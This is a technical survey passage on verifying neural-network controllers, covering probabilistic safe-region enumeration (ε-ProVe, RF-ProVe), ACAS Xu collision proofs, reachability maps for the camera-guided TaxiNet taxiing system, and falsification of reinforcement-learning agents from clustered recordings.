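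Random sampling does better if a tester only wants the size of the unsafe area. In a later paper on the same networks, the same group ran a million random inputs through network 2.7 and found a violation rate of 2.65%. The sampling error is about 0.04 percentage points at 99% confidence. The test took half a second, while CountingProVe took four hours. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that CountingProVe gives poor estimates when the rate is below about 1%. Splitting with a verifier is worth the effort when a tester needs proof that the rate is zero or wants to know where the violations are.

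### Listing the safe boxes

That later paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), presents a method called ε-ProVe. It splits boxes in the same way but replaces the verifier with random samples. The property is first rewritten as a single output that is negative when the network violates the property. ε-ProVe labels a box safe if all its sampled outputs are zero or higher, and unsafe if all are negative. It splits mixed boxes until they reach a minimum size and leaves out any that are still mixed.

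The guarantee comes from a result that Wilks published in 1942. Take *n* random points in a box and note the lowest output. How much of the rest of the box could have a lower one? Consider the part of the box with the very lowest outputs, and let it make up a share 1 − *R* of the volume. The noted value is too optimistic only if every sample missed this part. Each sample misses it with probability *R*, so all *n* miss it with probability *R*ⁿ:

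- confidence that at least a share *R* of the box lies within the sampled limit = 1 − *R*ⁿ

For *R* = 0.995 and *n* = 1,379, *R*ⁿ is just under 0.001, so if 1,379 random points in a box are all safe, a tester can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of the box is safe. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network.

The number of samples needed per box depends on the number of boxes. For one ACAS Xu network, the program returned 2,462 safe boxes. If the guarantee for each box had a confidence of 99.9%, the confidence that all of them held would be only about 9%. Marzari and colleagues therefore used 3,500 samples per box, which is enough for an overall confidence of 99.9% with up to 10,000 boxes.

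They also tested three networks that steer a robot without a map. Each has 22 inputs and chooses among five actions, and the property forbids a particular action in a dangerous situation, such as driving forward when an obstacle is ahead.

| | Safe boxes | Share of the volume in safe boxes | Safe share by random sampling | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
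| Robot 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |
| Robot 3 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% | 75.5 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 2,165 | 95.69% | 97.35% | 23.6 s |

An ordinary verifier confirmed that the second robot never violates the property. The other two choose the forbidden action in about 32% and 44% of the volume. The boxes miss one to three percentage points of safe space, so the method raises some false alarms in exchange for speed.

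Few people could make sense of the list itself, which for the first robot contains 545 boxes with 22 ranges each, or almost 12,000 ranges. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) criticises ε-ProVe for such fragmented results, which can even exhaust a computer's memory. The paper's successor method, RF-ProVe, trains many randomised decision trees on labelled samples and collects the leaves whose samples all have the same label. Each leaf is a box, which the program tests with enough samples to satisfy the same tolerance bound and discards if any sample fails. The boxes may overlap, but fewer are needed to cover the same space.

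### What the other half per cent may hide

The tolerance bound limits how much of a box can be unsafe, but not where the unsafe part is. A box that is 0.5% unsafe passes all 1,379 tests only one time in a thousand, but a box that is 0.05% unsafe passes about half the time. As with the Humanoid, an unsafe part with a small volume can still be wide. With the robot's 22 inputs, a block that fills 0.05% of the box spans 71% of each of the box's sides.

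The unsafe part could also be a thin layer. ACAS Xu operates at distances up to 60,760 feet. Suppose a box covers this whole range and the network gives a wrong advisory whenever the intruder is between 5,000 and 5,030 feet away. The layer fills about 0.05% of the box, but every aircraft on a collision course has to cross it. If the gap closes at 600 feet per second, the crossing takes 0.05 seconds. With one advisory per second, about 5% of these encounters would include a wrong advisory, a hundred times the layer's share of the volume.

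In a check on a small network with two inputs, Marzari and colleagues found much less than the guarantee permits. An exact counter examined all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe and found violations in only two of them, filling 0.03% and 0.05% of the box. (Their appendix gives the permitted share as 0.05%, but *R* = 99.5% permits 0.5%.)

### The methods in 2026

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares three programs for listing unsafe inputs on four tasks. The third program, PREMAP, uses proved bounds instead of samples. The tasks are Cart Pole; Lunar Lander; VCAS, a collision avoidance network that advises pilots to climb or descend; and Dubins rejoin, in which an aircraft has to return to a formation. Each table cell gives the share of the unsafe inputs that the program's boxes cover and the running time.

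| | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Cart Pole | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

An exact method needed 6,352 seconds for VCAS alone. PREMAP never puts a safe input in an unsafe box, while the sampling methods do so for at most 0.5% of the volume. That small error is acceptable given the time they save, particularly since it produces only false alarms.

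The unsafe inputs that the boxes miss are a bigger problem, because a user may take everything outside a list of unsafe regions to be safe. With a list of safe regions, a cautious user avoids whatever is left out, since it is unproved. For Cart Pole, about a quarter of the unsafe inputs would then be wrongly judged safe if the program listed unsafe regions, even with PREMAP. RF-ProVe stops once it reaches the coverage the user chose, so a user with more time can ask for higher coverage.

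All these results concern fully connected ReLU networks. Marzari and colleagues describe agents with memory and teams of agents as open problems, because such agents' decisions depend on past events as well as the current input. Transformers, the networks used in language models, pose another difficulty because their calculations, unlike a ReLU network's, don't break down into linear pieces.

### From one advisory to a whole flight

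Every proof so far concerns a single decision. One standard ACAS Xu property requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would satisfy this property each time, yet the drone would fly almost straight into the intruder. To rule this out, a proof has to include how the aircraft move and which advisory comes next.

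Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as two aircraft at the same altitude less than 500 feet apart. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions where the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier positions were left or the aircraft were out of range of each other. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. When they found a path from a safe distance to a collision, they refined the grid until the networks also failed without rounding.

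Bak and Tran found such collisions in the original networks. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that responds instantly to commands, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system, and real flights are harder, so the collisions are strong evidence against these networks, which were an early prototype. When Bak and Tran restricted the drone's speed further, they proved the rounded version of the system safe.

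Clavière and colleagues instead worked forwards from the moment the intruder appears, 8,000 feet away. They assumed fixed speeds and equal altitudes, and divided the intruder's possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes. For each box, they calculated a region certain to contain every path of the two aircraft, and split the box if that region included a collision. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved that no collision could follow from 90.3% of the starting states.

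The other 9.7% are undecided. They may include safe starts for which the calculated region was too wide to prove safety, starts from which the networks fail, and doomed starts. Clavière and colleagues proved about 75% of the starts safe when the intruder came from ahead on the left or right, and 85% to 100% elsewhere. An engineer can use a map of these results to decide where to collect more training data, which is hard to do with a list of 2,000 five-dimensional boxes.

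### Volume is not frequency

In their 2023 paper on counting, Marzari and colleagues suggest reading the violation rate as the probability of an unsafe decision. This is correct only if all inputs are equally likely. An agent's decisions determine which inputs it receives, so it may never enter a large unsafe region or may pass through a tiny one on every run.

Corsi and colleagues trained 25 agents to cross a grid with obstacles and let each take about 120,000 actions. None of the agents collided, but a verifier found violations in all of them, covering on average between 0.05% and 0.09% of the checked inputs. If the 120,000 actions had been spread evenly over the checked inputs, even the lower rate would have led to about 60 collisions per agent. When the agents started close to the violating inputs, between 1% and 2% of the runs ended in a collision.

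The effect was larger for five simulated robots that navigated without a map. Violations made up between 0.8% and 2.8% of the checked inputs. The robots collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary runs, but in 17% to 23% of runs that started near a violating input. The size of the unsafe region predicted the collision rate in these runs poorly: it was 19% for the robot with the smallest region and 21% for the robot with the largest. To estimate how often an agent will fail in use, a tester has to combine the map of unsafe regions with records of the states the agent visits.

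The map also applies only to the agent it came from. When Corsi and colleagues started four of the robots near the fifth robot's violating inputs, the four robots' collision rates stayed between 1% and 3%. In the grid, the unsafe regions moved even during the last stages of training, when the agents' performance hardly changed. Lin and colleagues found blocks of failures that were more similar across agents, probably because they mapped whole runs, which fail where the task is hard. Corsi and colleagues mapped single wrong decisions, which seem to depend more on the details of each network, so a tester has to redraw this kind of map after every round of training.

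## A camera-guided aircraft on the runway: tracing unsafe regions to causes

An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers, so a verifier can check its input space box by box. A network that steers by camera may receive 216,000 numbers, three colour values for each of 360 × 200 pixels, and nobody can specify which combinations look like a runway. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) therefore maps the aircraft's positions instead of its images. A simulator can render what the camera would see from each position, so researchers can also use the map to find the images associated with a failure.

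### TaxiNet and its steering rule

TaxiNet is the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centreline while they taxi. It uses a single camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested one version on 11,108 images and found average errors of about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees.

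Chakraborty and Bansal took their version of the task from Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (a different Katz from the author of *Reluplex*). A Cessna with a camera on its right wing taxis at a constant speed *v* of 5 metres per second. Its state consists of the distance *x* to the right of the centreline, the distance *y* along the runway, and the heading θ, which is positive when the aircraft points to the right. With x̂ and θ̂ for TaxiNet's estimates, the state changes at these rates:

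- *x* changes at *v* sin θ
- *y* changes at *v* cos θ
- θ changes at tan(−0.74 x̂ − 0.44 θ̂), with the angle in brackets in degrees and the result in radians per second

(The 2022 paper has the sine and cosine the wrong way round, and the later papers correct this.)

If the aircraft is 5 metres right of the centreline and parallel to it, and the network's estimates are correct, the aircraft turns left at about 3.7 degrees per second. If the network instead estimates that the aircraft is 5 metres left of the centreline, the aircraft turns right at the same rate, towards the edge of the runway.

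### The backward reachable tube

A backward reachable tube is the set of starting states from which a system enters a forbidden region within a given time. Here, the forbidden region is everything 10 metres or more from the centreline, so the tube contains the states from which the aircraft leaves the runway, called failure states.

To calculate the tube, Chakraborty and Bansal use the margin *l*(*s*) = 10 − |*x*|, the distance to the nearer edge, which is negative off the runway. The value V(*s*, *t*) is the smallest margin during a run that starts in state *s* at time *t* and ends at time *T*. If it is zero or less, *s* is in the tube. The smallest margin is either the present one or one still to come, so for a short time step Δ that takes the aircraft from *s* to *s*′:

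- V(*s*, *t*) = the smaller of *l*(*s*) and V(*s*′, *t* + Δ)

At the end of the run, V(*s*, *T*) = *l*(*s*), and a computer can work backwards from there. As the time step shrinks, the rule becomes a differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman variational inequality:

- min { ∂V/∂*t* + ∇V · *f*(*s*), *l*(*s*) − V } = 0

Here *f*(*s*) stands for the three rates of change above, and the first term in the braces is the rate at which V changes along the aircraft's path. That rate is zero until the aircraft comes closest to the edge. At that point, V equals *l*(*s*) and the second term is zero.

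The equation requires the turn rate in every state, but no formula supplies it, because it depends on what the camera sees. A numerical solution on a grid needs the turn rate only at the grid points, which makes the following procedure possible:

1. Lay a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points over positions up to 11 metres either side of the centreline and 100 to 250 metres along the runway, with headings up to 28 degrees either way.
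2. At each point, render the camera image in the flight simulator X-Plane, run TaxiNet on it and store the resulting turn rate.
3. Solve the equation backwards in time on the grid.
4. Choose states in the tube and look at the images the aircraft sees on its way off the runway.

The tester thus queries the policy in every grid state and calculates all the verdicts in one pass. Pranger and colleagues did not time this alternative for their drone. Here it took about 6.5 hours, mostly to render images and run TaxiNet. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a separate run from every state, at six seconds each, would take 67.5 days. (They put the number of runs at about 10⁵, but 67.5 days fits 10⁶, roughly the size of the grid.) Most of the saving probably comes from rendering each image only once. A tester could also avoid rendering new images at every step by simulating the runs with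 the stored turn rates.

### Comparing TaxiNet with perfect vision

To find out which failures were due to the network, Chakraborty and Bansal computed a second tube, keeping the steering rule but replacing TaxiNet's estimates with the true position and heading. This tube lies entirely inside the first. From any state in it, the aircraft leaves the runway even with perfect estimates. The network's errors cause the failures that start from the other states in the first tube.

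The ideal tube includes some states from which the aircraft could still be saved, because the steering rule stays fixed. Suppose the aircraft is 9 metres right of the centreline and points 20 degrees outwards. With perfect estimates, the rule turns it back at about 16 degrees per second at first, and then more slowly. According to the equations above, it crosses the edge after about 0.8 seconds. If the aircraft could steer at 30 degrees, it would straighten out after drifting only another half metre and stay on the runway. To prevent this failure, the engineers need to change the steering rule, not the network.

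### Edges, the camera and a misleading marking

Most of the failures due to the network started near the edges of the runway. TaxiNet's estimates were worst when the aircraft was close to an edge and pointed away from the centreline, and a plot of these errors looked much like the tube. Images from these states show only a small part of the runway, so they give the network little information to base its estimates on.

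The ideal tube is symmetrical, but the actual one is larger on the right. Chakraborty and Bansal attribute this to the camera on the right wing, which captures more of the runway when the aircraft is on the left. The images support this explanation, and a tester could check it by moving the virtual camera to the middle of the aircraft.

About 110 metres along the runway, the tube bulged on the right-hand side. When Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from a state in the bulge, TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it and off the runway. They then covered the marking in the images with a runway-coloured patch, and the aircraft taxied correctly from the same state. Since only the marking had changed, this is strong evidence that the marking caused the failure.

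They also computed a tube for night-time, in which the bulge was smaller. In the dark, the network could not detect the marking, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. When they brightened only the marking in a night-time image, the error in the estimated position grew. But at 190 metres, near the left edge, the aircraft succeeded in the morning and left the runway at night because the centreline was too faint.

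Random testing took an average of 145 simulated runs to find one failure like the one at the marking, and Chakraborty and Bansal argue from this that it struggles to find such failures. At six seconds per run, 145 runs take about 15 minutes, so a tester who wants one example can get it sooner from random runs than from the map, which took 6.5 hours. The map is more useful for finding out how far the failure extends and for comparing morning with night by overlaying two slices.

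The same method worked for a wheeled robot that navigates offices by camera. The robot clipped table corners, tried to pass through gaps that were too narrow, and drove into one particular wall. When Chakraborty and Bansal changed that wall's colour to match another wall, the network planned a better path. In both studies, a person had to inspect the images and guess the cause before testing it.

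### Training a failure detector on the map

No map of unsafe states exists for a new runway, so Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, trained a second network to recognise dangerous images. They computed tubes for five runways, three times of day, and clear and overcast skies. They labelled an image unsafe if the aircraft's state was inside the tube for those conditions.

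TaxiNet's own error was a simpler but misleading label. In some states its estimates were poor but the aircraft recovered, while in others a small error eventually took the aircraft off the runway. Proofs about single decisions have the same weakness. Disagreement between five separately trained copies of TaxiNet was no better, because in some states all five gave the same wrong answer.

The detector learned from 240,000 images of three runways in the morning and at night. The test used 120,000 evening images, including some from two new runways. Recall is the share of unsafe images that the detector flags, so recall below 100% means it judged some unsafe images safe. Chakraborty and colleagues tried a standard alarm threshold and a stricter one, which they set using 40,000 further images so that the detector would flag 99.5% of unsafe images. The table gives the results for clear skies.

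| Runway | In the training data | Recall, standard | Accuracy, standard | Recall, strict | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | yes | 98.8% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | yes | 99.4% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Eielson | yes | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Newark | no | 95.3% | 94.9% | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco | no | 99.4% | 84.8% | 99.9% | 72.3% |

The 99.5% guarantee holds only if new images resemble the ones used to set the threshold. At Newark they evidently did not, and the detector missed 1.9% of the unsafe images, almost four times the intended 0.5%. At San Francisco it missed hardly any, but more than a quarter of all its verdicts were false alarms. Many mistakes occurred near the boundary of the tube, where safe and unsafe images can look almost the same. The detector also did poorly with yellow lines on one test runway because no training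 runway had any.

When the detector raises an alarm, the aircraft can switch to a fallback. One fallback slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image. On one test case at Grant County, this reduced the share of the state space inside the tube from 25.75% to 14.83%. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported a reduction to 18.24%.

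The time limit may account for some of this improvement. At 25 images per second, an aircraft whose images are all flagged needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. The 2024 tubes cover ten seconds, in which it travels 37.5 metres. An aircraft that would leave the runway after 45 metres counts as safe only because the calculation stops before then.

### Retraining the network on its failures

Chakraborty and colleagues also used the map to improve TaxiNet. They took images from the unsafe regions at Grant County, labelled them with the true position and heading, and added them to the original training data. They had to include extra copies of the failure images to give them enough influence on the training.

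After one round of retraining, the tube was 20% smaller. On 125 random runs at Atlanta, which was not in the new data, the network's average error fell by 10%. But in one part of the Atlanta map, the retrained network did worse than the original, and some runs there still failed where another runway joined from the right. So engineers have to compute a new map after retraining, as they do with the maps of single decisions, and they can use the failures it reveals to retrain the network again.

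### One image for every state

The 2022 tube is based on one image per state in a given environment. On a real runway, the same position can produce many images, depending on dirt, shadows, skid marks and other aircraft. The map also describes the simulator, so its safe and unsafe regions apply to a real camera only as far as the simulated images match the real ones.

Katz and colleagues had allowed for variation by training a generator, a network that produces many plausible images for each state. They attached it to the controller, divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, and proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator's training images came from a 200-metre stretch that begins about 300 metres down the runway, whereas the misleading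 marking affected starting positions at about 110 metres. If both distances are measured from the same end, the generator never learned to produce that marking, and the proof does not contradict the failure.

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities. TaxiNet classified 96% of the images correctly when the aircraft pointed clearly to one side, but only 52% when it pointed clearly to the other. A model checker can use such a table to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. However, the model draws each error independently, while a marking can cause errors in one image after another. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses bright and dark images separately, which helps with errors that persist because the lighting stays the same.

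The taxiing controller is still used as a test case, for instance in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Recent work has focused on better substitutes for the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* trains an image generator to be most accurate in the pixels that affect the controller's action. This makes proofs easier, but the generator produces only one image per state.

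Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, instead give the generator a few physical settings, such as lighting, and let a verifier check the whole range of each. On the taxiing task, their images were closer to the simulator's than those of Katz and colleagues, with a typical pixel error of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for a generator of the same size. They ran their verification procedure only on another task, in which a car has to brake for an obstacle. Using an older generator for that task, they proved 6,536 of 10,000 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. They mark a whole cell unsafe after one failure, as Pranger and colleagues do with clusters. They point out that the proofs hold for the generated images, and that no proof links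 those images to what a camera would record.

### More dimensions and a less certain boundary

A grid quickly becomes too large as variables are added. At the speed of the 2022 study, a fourth variable with 101 values would raise the computing time from 6.5 hours to 27 days, and a fifth would raise it to more than seven years. For the five-variable office robot, Chakraborty and Bansal used a coarser grid of 24 million points, and the calculation took 6.5 days. Coarser grids miss more detail, and even on the runway, where neighbouring points were 1.5 metres apart lengthwise, the map can miss anything that affects the network only between them.

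For the 2024 tubes, Chakraborty and colleagues used DeepReach, which trains a neural network to satisfy the equation at sampled states instead of solving it on a grid. This took about 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid. The saving wasn't larger because they still had to render about a million images. Feng, Sahin and colleagues have since learned tubes for benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026). The number of dimensions is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022, but for a camera-guided system, each sampled state still needs an image.

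A learned tube's boundary can also be in the wrong place. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, explain that DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally, so it may label unsafe states safe as readily as it labels safe states unsafe. Their method trains the network to satisfy the equation with a small margin on the cautious side. An exact solution of the equation with this margin would never label an unsafe state safe, but a trained network only approximates that solution.

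On a three-variable problem in which one aircraft has to avoid another, DeepReach labelled 0.22% of the unsafe states safe, and ConDR 0.09%. With six variables, the figures were 1.23% and 0.06%. But ConDR raised slightly more false alarms, labelling up to 0.7% of the safe states unsafe.

Even the small error in the three-variable problem mattered once the map controlled an aircraft. Givens and colleagues let the aircraft fly straight ahead until the map labelled its state unsafe, then made it evade. In runs that began from safe states, against a pursuer that always turned towards the aircraft, it crashed into the pursuer 4.6% of the time when using DeepReach's map and never when using ConDR's. This is probably because such a system lets the aircraft fly right up to the boundary, where the map is least reliable.

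None of their test systems used a camera, so the size of the error in the TaxiNet tubes is unknown. The detector's results don't show it either, because Chakraborty and colleagues used learned tubes to label both the training and test images. If a tube wrongly labels a state safe, a detector that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

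## Agents without a given model: clustering recorded runs

The runway maps required a simulator that could place the aircraft in any position. Often a tester has no such simulator and no list of transition probabilities, only recordings of what the agent did. The tester can still estimate a model from the recordings by grouping the recorded states into clusters and counting how often the agent moved from one cluster to another.

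### From recordings to a graph

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, built graphs of this kind to explain agents to people, not to test them. Their program needs fewer than 500 recorded steps:

1. Record the state, the action and the next state at each step, along with the agent's own estimate of the reward still to come.
2. Scatter artificial points evenly among the recorded ones, and train a decision tree to tell the two apart. The groups of recorded points that the tree separates out become the clusters, or abstract states.
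3. For each cluster, count how many of the recorded steps that start there end in each of the other clusters.
4. Label the clusters in words, using descriptions that the user supplies, such as "the car is moving fast".

With n(*c*) for the number of recorded steps that start in cluster *c*, and n(*c*, *c*′) for the number of those that end in *c*′:

- estimated probability of moving from *c* to *c*′ = n(*c*, *c*′) / n(*c*)

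The recordings already include the agent's choices, so the graph doesn't need to represent actions separately. It is a Markov chain, a model with only states and the probabilities of moving between them. If 38 of 40 recorded steps from a cluster lead towards the goal and two lead to the hole, the estimated probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05.

These estimates can be rough. If 500 steps are spread evenly over 20 clusters, each cluster has only 25. Even if none of those 25 leads to an accident, the true probability of an accident from that cluster could be as high as 11%.

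The graphs are easy to read, though. In a user study, people who saw them correctly identified the agent's state and next action 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method.

### Checking the graph with Storm

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) turns these graphs into a safety test. Falsification is the search for cases in which a system breaks its safety requirement. The method first gives the graph to Storm, a model checker. A typical requirement is that, with probability at least 0.95, the agent reaches its goal within *T* steps without passing through an unsafe state on the way. An agent that idles forever would fail this check, although it passed the gridworld check.

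Counting alone can't put an accident into the graph that no recording contains. Le and colleagues therefore train a risk critic, a neural network that estimates the safety costs still to come if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*:

- risk(*s*, *a*) = the expected value of Σ γᵗ × *c*ₜ

Here *c*ₜ is the cost *t* steps from now, for example 1 for a collision, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later costs count for less. If a collision is certain in three steps and γ is 0.9, the risk is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The critic learns by making its estimate for each recorded step match that step's cost plus γ times its estimate for the next step.

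A cluster counts as unsafe if the critic's risk estimate for it exceeds a threshold. Storm reports a violation when it finds a sufficiently likely path to such a cluster, even if the agent has never had an accident there.

### Searching where the recordings are thin

If Storm finds no violation, the method searches for one by running the agent. To guide the search, it uses five further models trained on the recordings. These models tend to agree on familiar states, so strong disagreement about a state suggests that the recordings contain little like it. The search repeatedly alters states, gives priority to those with high risk and high disagreement, and runs the agent from them.

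Le and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In Navigation2 and Maze, the agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. In the third, it chooses insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, whose glucose must stay between 65 and 105 mg/dL. They compared their search with DRLFuzz, which follows estimated risk alone, and with a search that follows uncertainty alone. Each search was limited to 100 runs. They ran the search even where Storm had already found violations, so that they could compare the two stages.

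Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. The search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than Storm or DRLFuzz. DRLFuzz found the most in the insulin task, with 100.

Counts this close to the budget of 100 runs leave little room to compare methods. The search looks for the worst states it can find, so high counts don't mean that the agents usually fail. It also alters states artificially, so some may be states the agent could never reach, or states where it would fail whatever it did.

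Le and colleagues argue that their violations in the insulin task are more informative than DRLFuzz's because they lie further from the recordings. On a scale that accounts for the spread of the recorded data, DRLFuzz's violations averaged a distance of 5.8, and theirs averaged more than 49. When the search altered states up to 20 times, the distance rose to 534. A patient that far from every recording may not exist. The search also uses the critic's estimate to decide what counts as a violation, and a critic trained on the recordings is probably least reliable far from them. A tester who wants failures that will occur in practice might prefer the nearer violations.

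The most useful result came from adding a shield, which switches to a more cautious policy whenever the critic's estimate is too high. With the shield on, Storm found no violations in Maze or Navigation2, but the search found 63 and 57, respectively. Le and colleagues had warned that finding no violations with Storm doesn't prove an agent is safe, because the recordings may lack the relevant transition or the clusters may hide it. Their own search showed that Storm had missed violations in both environments.

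They also prove that the two stages together miss a violation with probability at most δ, which depends on how well the five models recognise unfamiliar states. But the proof assumes much of what a tester would want to find out, namely that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a cluster already marked as high-risk, and that the critic is accurate to within a fixed error for every state and action. A tester can't confirm either assumption for states missing from the recordings.

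### A path that no run follows

If Storm finds a violation, Le and colleagues "conclude with certainty that the policy is unsafe" and stop without a search. This is justified only if the agent can follow the path that Storm reports, and merging states into clusters can create paths that it can't. One cluster in their graph for Navigation2 covers positions to the left of the hazard, to the right of it and very close to it. An agent on the left presumably has to steer differently from one on the right to avoid the hazard.

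A small example with the delivery robot shows the problem. It has three states, besides the goal and the hole:

- *x*: the robot is at the west door. It always rolls slowly to *a*.
- *a*: the robot is one tile from the hole and moving slowly. It turns away and reaches the goal.
- *b*: the robot is on the same tile but moving fast. It rolls on and falls in.

No run from *x* ever passes through *b*. The recordings contain *b* only because some runs started there. Suppose the clustering algorithm gives too little weight to speed and merges *a* and *b* into one cluster, *M*. The graph now contains the path from *x* to *M* to the hole, which no run has followed or could follow. Its probability depends on how many runs of each kind the tester happened to record. With a threshold of 0.95, the verdicts are:

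| Recorded runs | Chance of a fall in the graph | Verdict on *x*, which is safe | Verdict on *b*, which is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from *x*, 50 from *b* | 0.5 | unsafe (false alarm) | unsafe (correct) |
| 99 from *x*, 1 from *b* | 0.01 | safe (correct) | safe (false safe verdict) |

The agent is the same in both rows. In the first, the policy does fail somewhere, so it is unsafe in a sense, but the reported path starts from the wrong state. An engineer might then change how the robot behaves at the west door, where nothing was wrong. If the robot never starts in *b* during normal use, the alarm is false. When a critic is used to label clusters as unsafe, there may have been no real accident.

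Small samples can also produce a violation by chance, just as a single failed run can cause a cluster to be labeled unsafe even though it meets a threshold below 1.

A violation in the graph is therefore a good reason to test the agent there, but not conclusive evidence. A tester who can run the agent should start it at the beginning of the reported path and see whether it has an accident. An accident would confirm the violation without relying on the clusters.

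Le and colleagues' own comparison suggests that this kind of merging is common. They measured how often the action shown for a cluster matched what the agent did, for both *CAPS* and k-means clusters.

| | Match with *CAPS* | Match with k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation2 | 83% | 60% |
| Maze | 51% | 36% |
| Insulin dosing | 37% | 25% |

The insulin agent chooses among 21 doses spaced only half a milliunit apart, so some mismatches may be between neighbouring doses. In Maze, though, even the better method shows the wrong action for about half of the clusters. With k-means, Storm found only two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other tasks. Poor clustering evidently caused it to miss violations, as in the second row of the robot example.

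A false path does less harm when engineers use it for training. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a program that builds a finite model from an agent's exploration, finds paths to danger in that model, and penalises the decisions along them. A false path makes the agent needlessly cautious for a while, but the program refines the model as the agent explores further.

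### Splitting clusters by what happens next

Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, have a partial remedy for false paths. Their method, CASTLE, also starts with clusters but can split one into several model states:

1. Record 2,500 runs, reduce each state to fewer numbers if necessary, and cluster the states with k-means.
2. Rewrite each run as a sequence of cluster labels and actions, with extra labels for starts, goals and failures.
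3. Arrange the sequences in a tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as their labels and actions are the same.
4. Merge two points in the tree if a statistical test finds no difference between what follows them.
5. Calculate the policy most likely to succeed in the resulting model, run it in the real environment, add the new runs to the recordings and repeat.

The model keeps the actions, so it is an MDP and not just a Markov chain. Suppose the fast robots in the example had come down a ramp. The sequences "west door, *M*" and "ramp, *M*" would lead to different results, so with enough recordings the algorithm would keep two separate states for *M*, and the false path would disappear. But the algorithm merges states by default, so if only one run in a hundred came down the ramp, the test could not detect the difference and the model would again show the ramp as safe.

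For Cart Pole, CASTLE reduced about 500,000 observed states to 128 clusters, then built a model with 213 states, with the additional states coming from extra labels and from splitting. Tappler and colleagues checked the models by running the policies calculated from them. In Cart Pole, the policy succeeded in 88% of runs. In Lunar Lander, it landed in 81% of runs when a person helped choose the clustering features, but in only 35% when the choice was automatic. In Cart Pole and Mountain Car, more clusters led to better policies, probably because smaller clusters merge fewer dissimilar states. A policy's success is evidence that the model is accurate along the routes the policy takes, but only weak evidence about the rest of the model.

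### Steering an agent into a test

The 2024 version of *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* added a way to test agents with the learned model. Muškardin's doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), describes it in detail. A policy calculated from the model steers to a chosen cluster, and then the agent under test takes over, so the tester doesn't need to be able to place an agent in a chosen state.

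The method chooses clusters by adding up the importance of the states that an agent visits in each one. A state's importance is the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent assigns to its available actions. This measure resembles the importance rank, but without a given model it relies on the agent's own value estimates, which may be wrong where the agent performs poorly.

The method then compares how often two agents fail from the same cluster, instead of labelling the cluster safe or unsafe. A single agent's failures would not reveal whether the cluster consists of doomed states, where failure is unavoidable. If one agent fails less often than the other, at least some of the other's failures were avoidable.

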